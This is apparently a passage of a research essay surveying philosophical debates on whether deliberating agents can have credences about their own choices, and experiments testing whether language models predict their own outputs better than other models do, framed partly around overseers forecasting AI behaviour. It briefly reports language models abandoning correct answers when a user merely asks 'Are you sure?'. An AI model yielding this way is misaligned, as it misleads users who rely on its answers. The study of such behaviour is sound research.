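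Another of Hájek's arguments is closer to the first-person argument. The philosopher Huw Price had suggested that deliberating agents have no evidence about what they will choose, and that their special authority over their actions overrides any such evidence. Hájek replies that agents usually have more evidence than onlookers. Both can know about the agent's past choices, but the agent may also notice a slight inclination, or "tickle", towards one option. If the agent has better evidence, it would be odd for only the onlooker to have a credence. However, Hájek does not show how reliably such inclinations predict choices, and premise 3 depends on that reliability.

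### Levi's answer to Rabinowicz

Levi replied to Rabinowicz with a bet on the better option. Suppose the agent who values A at 10 and B at 8 can buy a bet that returns 5 if they choose A. At a price of 5, buying the bet and choosing A gives 10, which is better than choosing B. The agent should be willing to pay that price, so their betting rate for A is 1. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that they will choose A. By Levi's weak thesis, B is then no longer an option, and a rule for choosing the better option has no alternative to exclude. To keep such rules from being empty, Levi rejects credences that also serve as betting rates on the agent's own options.

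Rabinowicz had already objected that an agent may want a combination without wanting one part of it alone. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if they have any doubt that they will change lanes. Similarly, an agent may be willing to buy the bet and choose A, but not to buy the bet by itself. Levi answers that agents control the whole combination, so they have no reason to doubt that they will carry it out. He agrees that a person considering the bet alone could have a credence about whether they will choose A, since they would not then be deliberating about A.

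Hájek raises two other difficulties for Levi. A rational person need not be certain that they will act rationally. And even someone who is certain that they will choose the better option may still be working out which one it is, so they cannot yet rule out either option.

Levi allows that a deliberating agent could have option credences, and he does not claim that they are incoherent in themselves, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that does not help the agent deliberate. This concession matters for premise 2, which does not require the credence to help the agent choose. A diner's credence of 0.7 in ordering the red wine might not help the diner choose, but it could help a waiter decide which bottle to bring up from the cellar.

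### Liu and Price on what the words mean

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "credence", "deliberation" and "agent". In one of their examples, a detective named Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was guilty. At lunch she found important new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, but she has not yet formed a new one. Anyone who takes time to revise their beliefs will have gaps like this, and Liu and Price see deliberation as another kind of revision.

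The example answers one of Hájek's main objections, that credences should not disappear when deliberation begins and return when it ends. But it also shows how easily one could say that Marple keeps a credence while she deliberates, since she may well remember the figure of 75% and mark it as under review. Whether that figure is still her credence depends on whether "credence" covers a stored estimate she no longer relies on.

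Liu and Price also give a deeper reason for the gap. People usually find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, as in the earlier rain example. Following the philosopher Richard Moran, Liu and Price say that people similarly answer "What will I do?" by considering what to do. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. While the guest is still making up his mind, he can answer the second question only by answering the first. He can learn what he will do by deciding, but he cannot at the same time treat his decision as something to predict from evidence.

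On this account, another person or a digital assistant on the guest's phone can still predict his order. If "agent" means the guest and his phone together, that agent has a credence about the toast. Liu and Price prefer to use "agent" for whoever takes responsibility for the decision, which excludes the phone.

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, also from 2019, Liu and Price apply this diagnosis to Joyce's disagreement with Levi. The philosopher Frank Ramsey defined credences by the bets people would accept, so his theory has no place for credences about a present choice. Joyce thinks an intention involves a kind of belief, so an agent who is coming to intend A is also becoming more confident that they will do A. Ramsey would say the same agent forms an intention and only later acquires a belief about it. Liu and Price think the two accounts differ mainly in what they call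 a belief, especially since Joyce agrees that deliberating agents may set aside evidence about their own acts.

The choice of words still matters for premise 2, because overseers need a number they can compare with how often the agent acts in a certain way. An estimate based on the agent's past choices is meant to match that frequency, but the strength of a half-formed intention may not match it, even if Joyce is right to count it as a credence. For example, an agent could lean only slightly towards A each time and still always choose A.

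### Vavova's intermediate view

In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova thinks Hájek's examples are too easy, because choosing a wine takes no willpower, unlike keeping a difficult resolution. In a case Vavova takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, someone who has kept about 30% of their past exercise resolutions is thinking about training for a marathon. If they believe they will succeed, they go against the evidence. But if they believe they will probably give up, it is hard to see how they can sincerely resolve to run.

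Vavova compares this with a second case, in which the person is sure to do the training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but Vavova argues that the runner should not treat them alike, because the runner cannot decide to win a lottery but can decide to keep training. A runner who regards giving up as something that will happen to them is mistaken about what they control, and may make failure more likely.

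*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a similar mistake. In its example, a man who has come into money predicts that he will probably gamble it away, although he agrees that he should not. Planning around an expected failure can be responsible, but such a prediction can also be a way of giving in to a fault.

Vavova thinks deliberation "complicates" prediction by changing how the evidence bears on the agent's thinking, but does not conclude that deliberating agents have no credences or should ignore their records. A long-time smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail can respond by choosing a calmer month and asking friends for help. Vavova suggests that the runner's credence in failure could be lower than the record indicates, or that the record could be weaker evidence when the outcome is up to the runner.

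If the runner's credence is meant as a forecast, the first suggestion can make it less accurate. Suppose that 30% of runners with this record keep their resolutions and that nothing else distinguishes them. The bookmaker who always states 0.30 has an average squared error of 0.21. If each runner states 0.60 because success is up to them, their average squared error is 0.30. Their confidence may help them train and might even raise the success rate, but unless it does, the bookmaker's forecast is more accurate.

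### The consequence for premises 2 and 3

If the strong thesis is right, premise 2 is false for the choice an agent is still making. An onlooker can have a credence of 0.8 that the agent will choose A while the agent has none, so the comparison in premise 3 lacks a first-person credence. Rabinowicz considers a milder form of the thesis, in which people can switch between choosing and predicting but cannot do both at once. On that version, an agent who is interrupted and asked for a prediction might give a sensible answer, but would have to set it aside to go on deliberating.

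Onlookers also face limits. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) shows this with the case of Bob, who likes to defy predictions. A machine predicts Bob's actions with 99% accuracy when he has not seen its forecasts. But if he sees a forecast that gives an action a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if he sees a lower probability, he does. Any forecast Bob sees therefore has a squared error of at least 0.25. The machine can avoid this problem by hiding its forecast from him. Bob could not do the same if he were making the forecast himself and reacted to it in the same way.

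The objections to the strong thesis are persuasive enough that the thesis gives little reason to reject premise 2 outright. The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure option credences, and the uselessness argument leaves open whether people have them. But a credence can be rational without being more accurate than anyone else's. The diner who notices a slight inclination towards the red has evidence that the friend lacks, but the friend may know that the diner ordered white at nine of their last ten dinners after leaning towards red at first each time.

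## How making a decision differs from learning a fact

A diner who notices an inclination towards the red wine has learned a fact about themselves, and an observant friend could learn it too. But when the diner chooses the red, they become confident about what they will drink because they have made up their mind, perhaps without discovering anything new about themselves. Some philosophers think that people who have decided know what they will do without relying on evidence. Outsiders have only evidence to go on, so if these philosophers are right, premise 3 of the first-person argument may be easier to defend.

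### Bayes' rule and the two questions

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a credence. Suppose the friend thinks the diner is equally likely to order red or white, and then hears them order steak. The friend remembers that the diner had steak on 60% of the evenings when they drank red and 20% of those when they drank white. Out of 100 evenings split equally between the wines, the diner would have steak with red on 30 and steak with white on 10. Red goes with 30 of the 40 steak evenings, so the friend's credence in red should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If P(A) is the credence in A before evidence E arrives, the new credence is P(A) × P(E given A) ÷ P(E), which here is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4.

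The diner instead considers how the red tastes and what it costs, which are reasons for ordering it and only indirectly evidence that they will. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates predicting from deciding by the reasons people use. A player might predict that they will lose a match because their opponent is stronger, or decide to lose it to save their strength. Either way, they end up expecting to lose. They answer "Will I lose?" when they predict, and a spectator could ask the same question about them. When they decide, they answer "Shall I lose?", which nobody else can answer for them.

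Predicting a decision is also different from making it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in a volunteer's brain and promise to make the volunteer decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and so expects to walk. But the volunteer still has to decide to walk in order to walk intentionally.

Unlike the crowding-out thesis, Hieronymi doesn't conclude that people must set predictions aside while they decide. Someone wondering whether to adopt a child might trust a close friend's confident prediction that they will. They can believe the friend while still weighing the reasons, and trust the friend more as those reasons start to persuade them. In this case the friend, an outsider, has a good forecast before the person decides, and the person relies on it.

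### Knowing an action by intending it

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) is the best-known defence of the view that people know their own intentional actions without observing themselves. In one of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. On Anscombe's view, an intention is like the shopping list, because the action is supposed to match it, whereas a prediction is like the detective's record.

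The philosophers Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that deciding gives people a similar certainty about what they will do later. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić, 2012) illustrates this with someone who goes to the park every Wednesday. A detective could predict the next visit from that habit, but the person would settle the question by considering whether to go.

Reasons for going to the park don't show that anyone will get there, so defenders of this view have to explain why the resulting belief counts as knowledge. Hieronymi suggests that people have a "default entitlement" to rely on their own agency, so until something shows they are wrong, they can conclude directly from their reasons for doing something that they will do it.

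Marušić's comparison with arithmetic makes the entitlement plausible but shows its limits. Someone who does a long calculation correctly can know the answer without collecting evidence that they are good at arithmetic. But if an equally good mathematician then gets a different answer, the first person no longer knows the answer, even if they were right. Marušić argues that evidence that someone is likely to fail undermines their knowledge of what they will do in the same way. Otherwise, an outsider who knew that someone had made a decision could know that they would carry it out, however often such people fail.

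### Beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman tries to explain this knowledge while keeping the connection between belief and evidence. He treats an intention as a self-fulfilling belief, one where believing that you will do something leads you to do it. Suppose the diner is sure that believing "I'll have the red" would lead them to have the red, and that the same goes for the white. They will then have good evidence for whichever belief they adopt, because holding the belief makes it true. Velleman calls this liberty to adopt either belief "epistemic freedom".

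Liu and Price describe how Joyce uses the idea to answer an objection to his own theory. An agent who changes their mind seems to go from being certain of one decision to being certain of another without learning anything, which looks irrational. Joyce replies that the agent's confidence in "I decide to do A" rises as A comes to look better, and that this rise is evidence that they will decide on A.

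Joyce later named the resulting principle the evidential autonomy thesis. It holds that free agents, while deliberating, need not match their beliefs about their own acts to the evidence they had beforehand. His 2007 paper *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* applies it to choices in which an act is correlated with facts that it may not cause. The paper argues that agents can create evidence about what they will do that outweighs the earlier correlations. The thesis applies only to acts that an agent is deliberating about now and regards as depending entirely on their decision, so it does not cover what they will do after deliberating again next week.

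Liu and Price test the thesis on a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but someone with evidence about the toss could still have predicted the result. Liu and Price conclude that the difference must lie in the process of choosing, because people who are deliberating are not weighing evidence about themselves.

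That may be a good description of deliberation, but the coin example is still a problem for premise 3. A belief can make itself true even when someone else could have predicted that the agent would adopt it. In Skyrms's model, an outsider who knew the agent's values could make that prediction.

### Grice's demand for evidence

Paul Grice agreed that people who intend to do something believe that they will do it. In his 1971 lecture *Intention and Uncertainty*, he asked what entitles them to that belief, since believing something only because they want it to be true would be wishful thinking. On his account, a person who intends an act wills it and believes that willing it will bring it about. They need grounds for believing that their will is effective, as they would for any other belief about cause and effect.

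Velleman accepts part of this demand. According to Marušić, Velleman thinks people are entitled to intend something only if they have reason to believe that they will do it if they intend to. The philosopher Rae Langton objects that, before forming the intention, people have evidence only for the conditional claim "if I intend it, I will do it", so they have to make a leap of faith to reach "I will do it".

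Grice's demand for evidence that intentions are effective makes the agent's advantage look smaller. That evidence comes largely from how often the agent has done what it intended, and overseers can usually keep a better record of this than the agent can.

Other philosophers, including Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman, deny that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. In Davidson's example, a man pressing hard on a sheet of paper intends to make ten legible carbon copies but doubts that he is succeeding. If Davidson is right, an intention alone does not provide the credence that premise 2 needs. Marušić replies that it is irrational to say "I will do it, and it is likely that I won't". But the oddity may come from the unqualified "I will do it", since "I intend to do it, but I may well fail" is an ordinary thing to say.

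### A resolution that most people break

Marušić's main example is someone who has decided to quit smoking. They throw away their cigarettes, tell their family they won't smoke any more and move their dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But they have read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they quit for good, and they have no reason to think their will is stronger than other people's. Should they base their belief about whether they will smoke again on their resolution or on the base rate, which is how often such attempts succeed?

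The argument for relying on the base rate starts with the smoker's doctor, to whom the statistics give reason to expect a relapse even if the doctor knows all about the decision. The smoker has the same evidence, so it seems they should expect a relapse too. Joyce leans towards a similar view of the tyrant and the brain lesion, despite his thesis about evidential autonomy. The agent he describes reasons that they are "nobody special", so if they lack the lesion, their chance of shooting is still 10%, however convinced they are that they will shoot.

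Marušić thinks the smoker should believe that they will keep the resolution. A smoker who expects to relapse cannot sincerely tell their family that they have stopped, and has little reason to change the reservation. Quitting is also up to them, in the sense that they can fail only if they stop trying. Marušić argues that when something is up to us, our reasons for doing it should determine what we believe about it. So if it is reasonable for the smoker to resolve to quit, it is also reasonable for them to believe that they will.

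Marušić rejects choosing a credence between these two answers because a person who gives a train a 0.66 chance of being on time cannot sincerely assert that it will be, and a promise of lifelong marriage should require at least as much confidence as that assertion. This is a good point about promises, but an overseer who wants a forecast would be happy with 0.66.

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler show more exactly how a resolution differs from a forecast. In their version of the marathon case, the runner has an 80% chance of winning a place and, given a place, an 80% chance of actually running. The runner can make the decision conditional on winning a place or on not having an injured ankle, since an injury is a reason not to run. The runner cannot sensibly make it conditional on still feeling like running that morning, because wanting to stay in bed is no reason to stay there.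 A runner who decides "I will run" therefore leaves out a loss of motivation, one of the most likely causes of failure. A bookmaker has to count it, and Marušić and Schwenkler accept that "no bookie will think in the way that we do".

They also say that the 20% chance of giving up prevents the runner from knowing that they will run, but that the runner can still reasonably believe it. That belief may suit someone trying to keep a resolution, but the base rate is still the better forecast, as it was for Vavova's runner.

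Another problem is which base rate to use. *The Promising Puzzle* argues that our evidence often supports believing that we will succeed where many others have failed. Marušić mentions a story in which Charles de Gaulle announced on television that he was giving up smoking. A president who has told the whole country probably has better odds of quitting than the average smoker, but anyone who watched the broadcast could raise their estimate of his chances for the same reason.

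People can also use the evidence to change the outcome. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, who knows that he probably won't finish a book review if he agrees to write it. He could raise the stakes by betting that he will finish, or he could decline the invitation. Hieronymi thinks the professor can use his record both to predict what he will do and to plan differently, while Marušić would have him use it only for planning. Premise 3 requires that he can use the record for prediction.

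### What an announcement does to the agent's lead

Suppose a coding agent repairs the program (option A) in 70% of projects of a certain kind, so an observer starts with a credence of 0.7. The agent then has a chance to announce its decision. It announces A in 95% of the cases where it goes on to do A, and in 10% of the cases where it does not. Over 1,000 projects, the numbers would be:

| | Does A | Does not do A | Share that do A |
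|---|---|---|---|
| Announces A | 665 | 30 | 95.7% |
| Does not announce A | 35 | 270 | 11.5% |

After hearing the agent announce A, the observer should raise their credence in A from 0.7 to 665/695, or about 0.957. If the agent does not announce A, the observer should lower it to about 0.115. Listening to the agent reduces the observer's average squared error from 0.21 to about 0.06.

Now suppose the agent announces A if and only if it has decided on A. Between the decision and the announcement, it has information the observer lacks, so it can give A a credence of 0.957 while the observer is still at 0.7. Once it truthfully announces the decision, the observer can also assign 0.957, and the agent no longer has an advantage. If the agent treats its decision as settling the matter and assigns A a credence of 1, its average squared error in these cases is 0.043, slightly worse than the observer's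 0.041.

The same calculation explains why the smoker's announcement would not change the doctor's estimate. Suppose that one in ten resolutions to quit smoking succeeds. Everyone in the statistics had resolved to quit, and those who failed may have told their families just as firmly as those who succeeded. The announcement is equally likely either way, so the doctor's credence stays at 0.1. An agent's decision is useful evidence of what it will do only if agents that make that decision are more likely to act accordingly than agents that don't.

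A defender of non-evidential self-knowledge would say that this treats the agent as an instrument that gives readings about itself. The observer needed a record of past projects to reach 0.957, while the agent needed only its reasons for repairing the program. The defender can also accept that the agent loses its lead over the observer once it announces its decision. Richard Moran, whose account Liu and Price follow, thinks that people who have decided what to do can pass on their knowledge by telling others. The listener's knowledge still depends on the speaker having made up their mind. Hieronymi, following Moran, also doubts that "evidence" describes another person's word well. For example, someone who trusts a friend's promise doesn't consult statistics about the friend's promises.

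This reply concerns where the agent's view comes from, and it may well be right about people, but Premise 3 is about accuracy. The agent did something else in 30 of the 695 projects where it announced A. To forecast better than the observer after the announcement, it would have to recognise some of those cases in advance, and being entitled to trust its own decisions does not help it do that. It might notice that some decisions are less firm than others, but it could tell the observer that too.

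On either view, the agent keeps one advantage, because nobody can be told of its decision before it has made one. It regains this advantage whenever it changes its mind, until it reports the change. But an observer with a good record of similar cases may be able to predict the decision without waiting for the report.

### Whether free choice limits both sides

All these calculations assume that the forecast doesn't affect the choice. The philosopher Amanda Askell drops that assumption in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, using the case of Bob, who defies any prediction he sees. She argues that free choice limits prediction even if the forecaster has full information about the agent and the agent's way of choosing isn't random.

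Her argument shows that three assumptions cannot all be true:

- Some process accurately predicts what any process will do.
- Some process always does something other than what it receives as a prediction of its behaviour.
- The two can be combined, so that the defiant process receives the accurate prediction.

A prediction cannot be accurate if the defiant process acts against it. Askell compares this to the halting problem, a result in computer science that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. She thinks we could simply accept that predictions sometimes fail when they affect what they predict.

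Joyce would object that it is always bad reasoning to conclude "I should do A" from either "I am likely to do A" or "I am unlikely to do A." Askell answers that Bob may enjoy proving predictions wrong, in which case a prediction that he will do A gives him a reason to do something else.

Few agents are as contrary as Bob, and a forecast that influences a choice can still be accurate. Suppose an agent shown a forecast *q* that it will choose A then chooses A with probability 0.8 − 0.4*q*. A forecast of 0.8 would lower that probability to 0.48, but a forecast of about 0.57 would be accurate, since the resulting probability is also about 0.57. No forecast shown to Bob can be accurate because his probability of choosing A jumps from one extreme to the other at a forecast of 0.5.

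In principle, Askell's limit applies to any forecaster whose prediction reaches the agent. It affects the agent's own forecasts more because the agent cannot hide them from itself. Askell sees one exception for an agent in Bob's position. If it cannot help forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting, it cannot defy that prediction. But this exception applies only after the agent has formed the intention, and while still deliberating, it may react to its own forecast. For a language model, the separate observer role described earlier avoids the problem.

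## Predicting one's own answer to a single prompt

In experiments on single answers, a model forecasts its answer to a prompt in one conversation and answers the prompt in another, so the forecast cannot affect the answer. A second model can attempt the same forecast, which makes it easy to compare the model with an outsider.

### The test step by step

The standard test, which Binder and colleagues introduced, compares self-prediction (a model's forecast of its own behaviour, made without first producing that behaviour) with cross-prediction (a different model's forecast of the same behaviour). With Llama 70B as the model to predict and GPT-4o as the outsider, it works as follows:

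1. The researchers give Llama thousands of short prompts and record its answers. Some prompts ask for the next item in a list of numbers or animals, and others ask for a choice, such as whether a company should raise its prices.
2. They write a question about a property of each answer. The question quotes the prompt and asks, for instance, whether Llama's answer would be an even number, what its second letter would be, or whether it would be the more wealth-seeking option.
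3. They finetune Llama on these questions, with the true properties as the correct responses. This slightly changes Llama's behaviour, so they record its answers again.
4. They finetune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's new answers.
5. They ask both models about sets of prompts that neither saw in training, and check the forecasts against what Llama actually does.

If both models relied only on their training examples, Llama should not consistently predict better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o even has a slight advantage, because it trains on the behaviour it will have to predict, while Llama trains on answers it gave before finetuning.

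Binder and colleagues trained the models on 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts and tested them on the same properties with six other sets. Neither model could write out reasoning before its forecast. Their baseline was the score a forecaster would get by ignoring the prompt and always giving the most common response to that type of question. If a model produces even numbers 80% of the time, this forecaster scores 80% on the even-or-odd question.

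### The first results

Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as the baseline. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting its own answers from 32.6% to 49.4%, while Llama, trained on the same kind of data about GPT-4o, reached only 36.6%. Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the difference can't come from one being better at prediction overall. More data did not seem to help either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at around 35% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

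The advantage was large, but even the models that predicted themselves were wrong slightly more often than right when averaged over the properties.

Binder and colleagues also tested calibration. The training examples contained only each model's most probable answer, not its probability. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then a well-calibrated model, asked repeatedly for the second letter of its answer, should say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The researchers sampled answers and forecasts 20 times for each prompt and measured the average gap between their frequencies. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training reduced Llama's gap from 23.0 points to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. Llama's improvement was smaller for other properties.

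This is the closest the experiments come to measuring a model's credence about its own answer. But the models did not state probabilities; the researchers inferred them from repeated forecasts. Anyone who can collect 20 forecasts from a model could instead collect 20 answers and estimate the probabilities directly.

A third experiment tested whether the models were reciting a fixed description of themselves. Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further examples of self-prediction. On prompts where this changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old answers 21.7% of the time. If it had been reciting a memorised description, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

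### Where the advantage disappeared

The models did no better than the baseline at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. GPT-4o also did no better than the baseline at predicting the third word of its own output.

Another failure concerned behaviour that overseers care about more. Language models sometimes abandon an answer when a user merely asks "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict whether it would give way with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline. But GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 76.5%. Llama had learned something true about itself, but an outsider could learn it just as well. (Forecasting how often a model gives way across many conversations, as Blandfort and Pawar asked models to do, is a separate task.)

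The training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. The models got better at predicting their own tokens, a task similar to those they had practised, but they did not improve consistently on other questions about themselves and their circumstances. They were no better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Self-simulation as the mechanism

Binder and colleagues suggest that the successful forecasts come from self-simulation, which they illustrate with a prompt that ends "Near the summits of Mount". Asked for the second letter of its continuation, the model would first arrive internally at "Fuji", as it would if it were completing the sentence. Later layers would then extract the "u", all in a single run and without the model writing "Fuji" down.

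This would explain why the forecasts followed the change in GPT-4o's behaviour, because finetuning that changes the computation behind the answers also changes the simulation. It would also explain the calibration result if the simulation produces a range of likely answers instead of one.

A model's forecast of its own answer, made without written reasoning, would fail on long outputs because each token depends on those before it. Even the third word of an answer depends on the first two. To predict what it would call the main character of a story, a model would have to work out the opening words, then the words that follow from them, and so on until the character appeared. The model runs its network once for every token when it writes the story, but a forecast without written reasoning has to come from far fewer runs, each with a fixed number of layers.

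An answer's length may matter less when its first few words settle the property being predicted. A refusal can run to several paragraphs, for example, but is often clear from the first sentence. A model might then be able to predict that it will refuse, even if it cannot predict the rest of its answer.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, looked for computation shared between a model's answers and its reports about them. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint in the prompt. They then used activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run of a network with those from another. Patches that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its report about the hint, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network. Some correlation is expected because both tasks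 begin with the same question, but it was only 0.53 in a version of the model whose reports did not follow its current behaviour. The difference suggests that the first model's reports had come to reuse the computation behind its answers, as self-simulation requires.

The reports also followed changes in behaviour that their training labels did not reflect. Guo and colleagues took all the labels from the original model, whose behaviour then drifted slightly during training. When the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's reports matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of people in online stories, and 63% for whether a user's stated role would change a refusal. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its ordinary answers close to the original ones. Because the comparison is between a model and its earlier self,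 it does not show that the model would predict its own behaviour better than an outsider would.

### Predicting whatever resembles oneself

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), three of the four researchers behind the temperature experiment offer another explanation for the results. A model may predict other models better the more they resemble it, and it resembles itself most of all. For example, one model might usually continue a list of animals with "cat" and another with "bear". If each gives its own usual answer when asked to predict either model's, each will predict itself better than the other model does. This would produce the pattern Binder and colleagues found without either model having special access to itself.

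Cross-prediction training should teach the outside model not to rely on its own habits, but it may only partly succeed. The experiment with Claude's answers doesn't settle the question either, because the finetuned GPT-4o resembled itself more than it resembled the original GPT-4o.

To separate the two explanations, Song and colleagues compared 21 open models, some of them nearly identical. The language study's first experiment used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They measured each model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the sentences as text, and indirectly, by asking it which sentence was better English or whether a sentence was acceptable. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's.

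On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed most, the correlation between responses and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The correlation was higher between similar models, but a model's responses matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. A second experiment, in which the models chose between possible next words, had the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no right answer for the models to converge on.

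The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Song and colleagues did not finetune their models for self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. Song and colleagues' study shows that such self-knowledge doesn't appear by default in the models they tested, and that a fair test of it needs an outside predictor that closely resembles the target.

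The similarity explanation is also compatible with self-simulation. A model that predicts answers by running its own answering process will do well at predicting itself and any other model that works in nearly the same way. The disagreement is over whether a model has any advantage in predicting itself beyond this similarity. This matters to developers, who usually have earlier versions of a model and other models from the same training. If one of those can make the same forecast with no more computation, the model's access is not privileged.

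*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) provides some evidence that a model's close relatives can describe its features about as well as the model itself can. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, where a feature is a direction in the activations that tends to correspond to recognisable content, such as the names of cities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and a version finetuned to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70.3.

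Part of that gap may exist because another model's activations are hard to read. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch how to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format, but 74.1 when the researchers trained the translation beforehand. Li and colleagues think the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other.

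### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Another experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to explain in this way, because the forecaster reads only text. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored 8.9%, mostly because it rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. Qwen also predicted the effects of activation patching on its own output more accurately than Llama did (64.0% versus 54.1%).

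*Would this change your answer?* reports the opposite result with a similar pair of models. Its data come mainly from real user conversations. An investigating model looks for surprising behaviour in these conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator changed the parameter names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

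The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no claims about whether an edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the process with claims about Llama. On well over a thousand new claims about each target, the target was no better at judging these claims than the other model. Training improved both models' forecasts, which came close to those of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that read the same transcripts but had no training on the target.

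*Would this change your answer?* offers two possible reasons for the difference from the hint experiment. Privileged access may be fragile, appearing only in some set-ups. Or it may emerge only after a forecaster has learned the target's general habits, which takes longer when the behaviour is more varied. If so, a larger dataset might reveal an advantage.

Self-simulation suggests a further reason. In the hint experiment, Qwen had to predict a single letter, which takes one run. In the conversations, the claim was about how frequently a behaviour would occur, and the behaviour was often a mistake or an odd choice somewhere in a long response. A model could not simulate several long responses to an edited prompt before saying yes or no. Both forecasters could also read the original response, which gave the outsider much of the evidence it needed.

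The failure does not seem to have occurred because training changed the answers the model was predicting. In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen in a way that kept its ordinary behaviour almost exactly the same, and its forecasts still did not improve.

### Forecasts without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* introduced Introspect-Bench in March 2026, which tests models as their developers released them. It contains 796 examples of four tasks. In the first, a model predicts a particular word among the first ten of its answer. In the second, it predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing. The other two test whether a model can identify the question behind one of its answers and whether it can guess a secret word from clues it wrote, so they provide little evidence about future choices.

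Across the suite, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, with a *p*-value of 0.021 (a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage). However, Premise 3 of the first-person argument requires the AI to beat the best outsider, and this comparison used the average score of other models that had no training on the target's behaviour. The result could also arise because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models, since the benchmark doesn't compare each model with a near-identical one.

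The ethical dilemmas in *Me, Myself, and π* are more relevant to choices than most of the other tests. The researchers had a model reason through each dilemma ten times and recorded how strongly it favoured each option. They then asked it to predict this result without reasoning and, separately, to answer the dilemma immediately. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. The paper concludes that the model had access to its long-term behaviour.

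A simpler possible explanation is that asking for a prediction helped just by making GPT-5.2 less confident. The measure of closeness was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a model chooses option A 70% of the time after reasoning, an immediate answer that gives A a probability of 99% has a divergence of about 0.78. A forecaster who knows nothing about the model and always says 50% has a divergence of about 0.08.

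The paper's explanation of the mechanism also gives reason to doubt that the model has privileged access. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction made the network spread its attention over more of the dilemma, and this explained about 24% of the change in the model's preference in the case examined. The researchers think it led to a broader analysis. But a model that considers a dilemma more carefully may come closer to its eventual choice without having any information about that choice, and an outsider could consider the dilemma more carefully too.

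### Whether an answer will be correct

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for privileged information in models' activations rather than in their reports. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and compared probes that used the model's own activations with probes that used other models' activations for the same question.

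Over whole datasets, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because models tend to find the same questions hard. On factual questions, pairs of models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so signs that one model would fail were also good evidence about the other. The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

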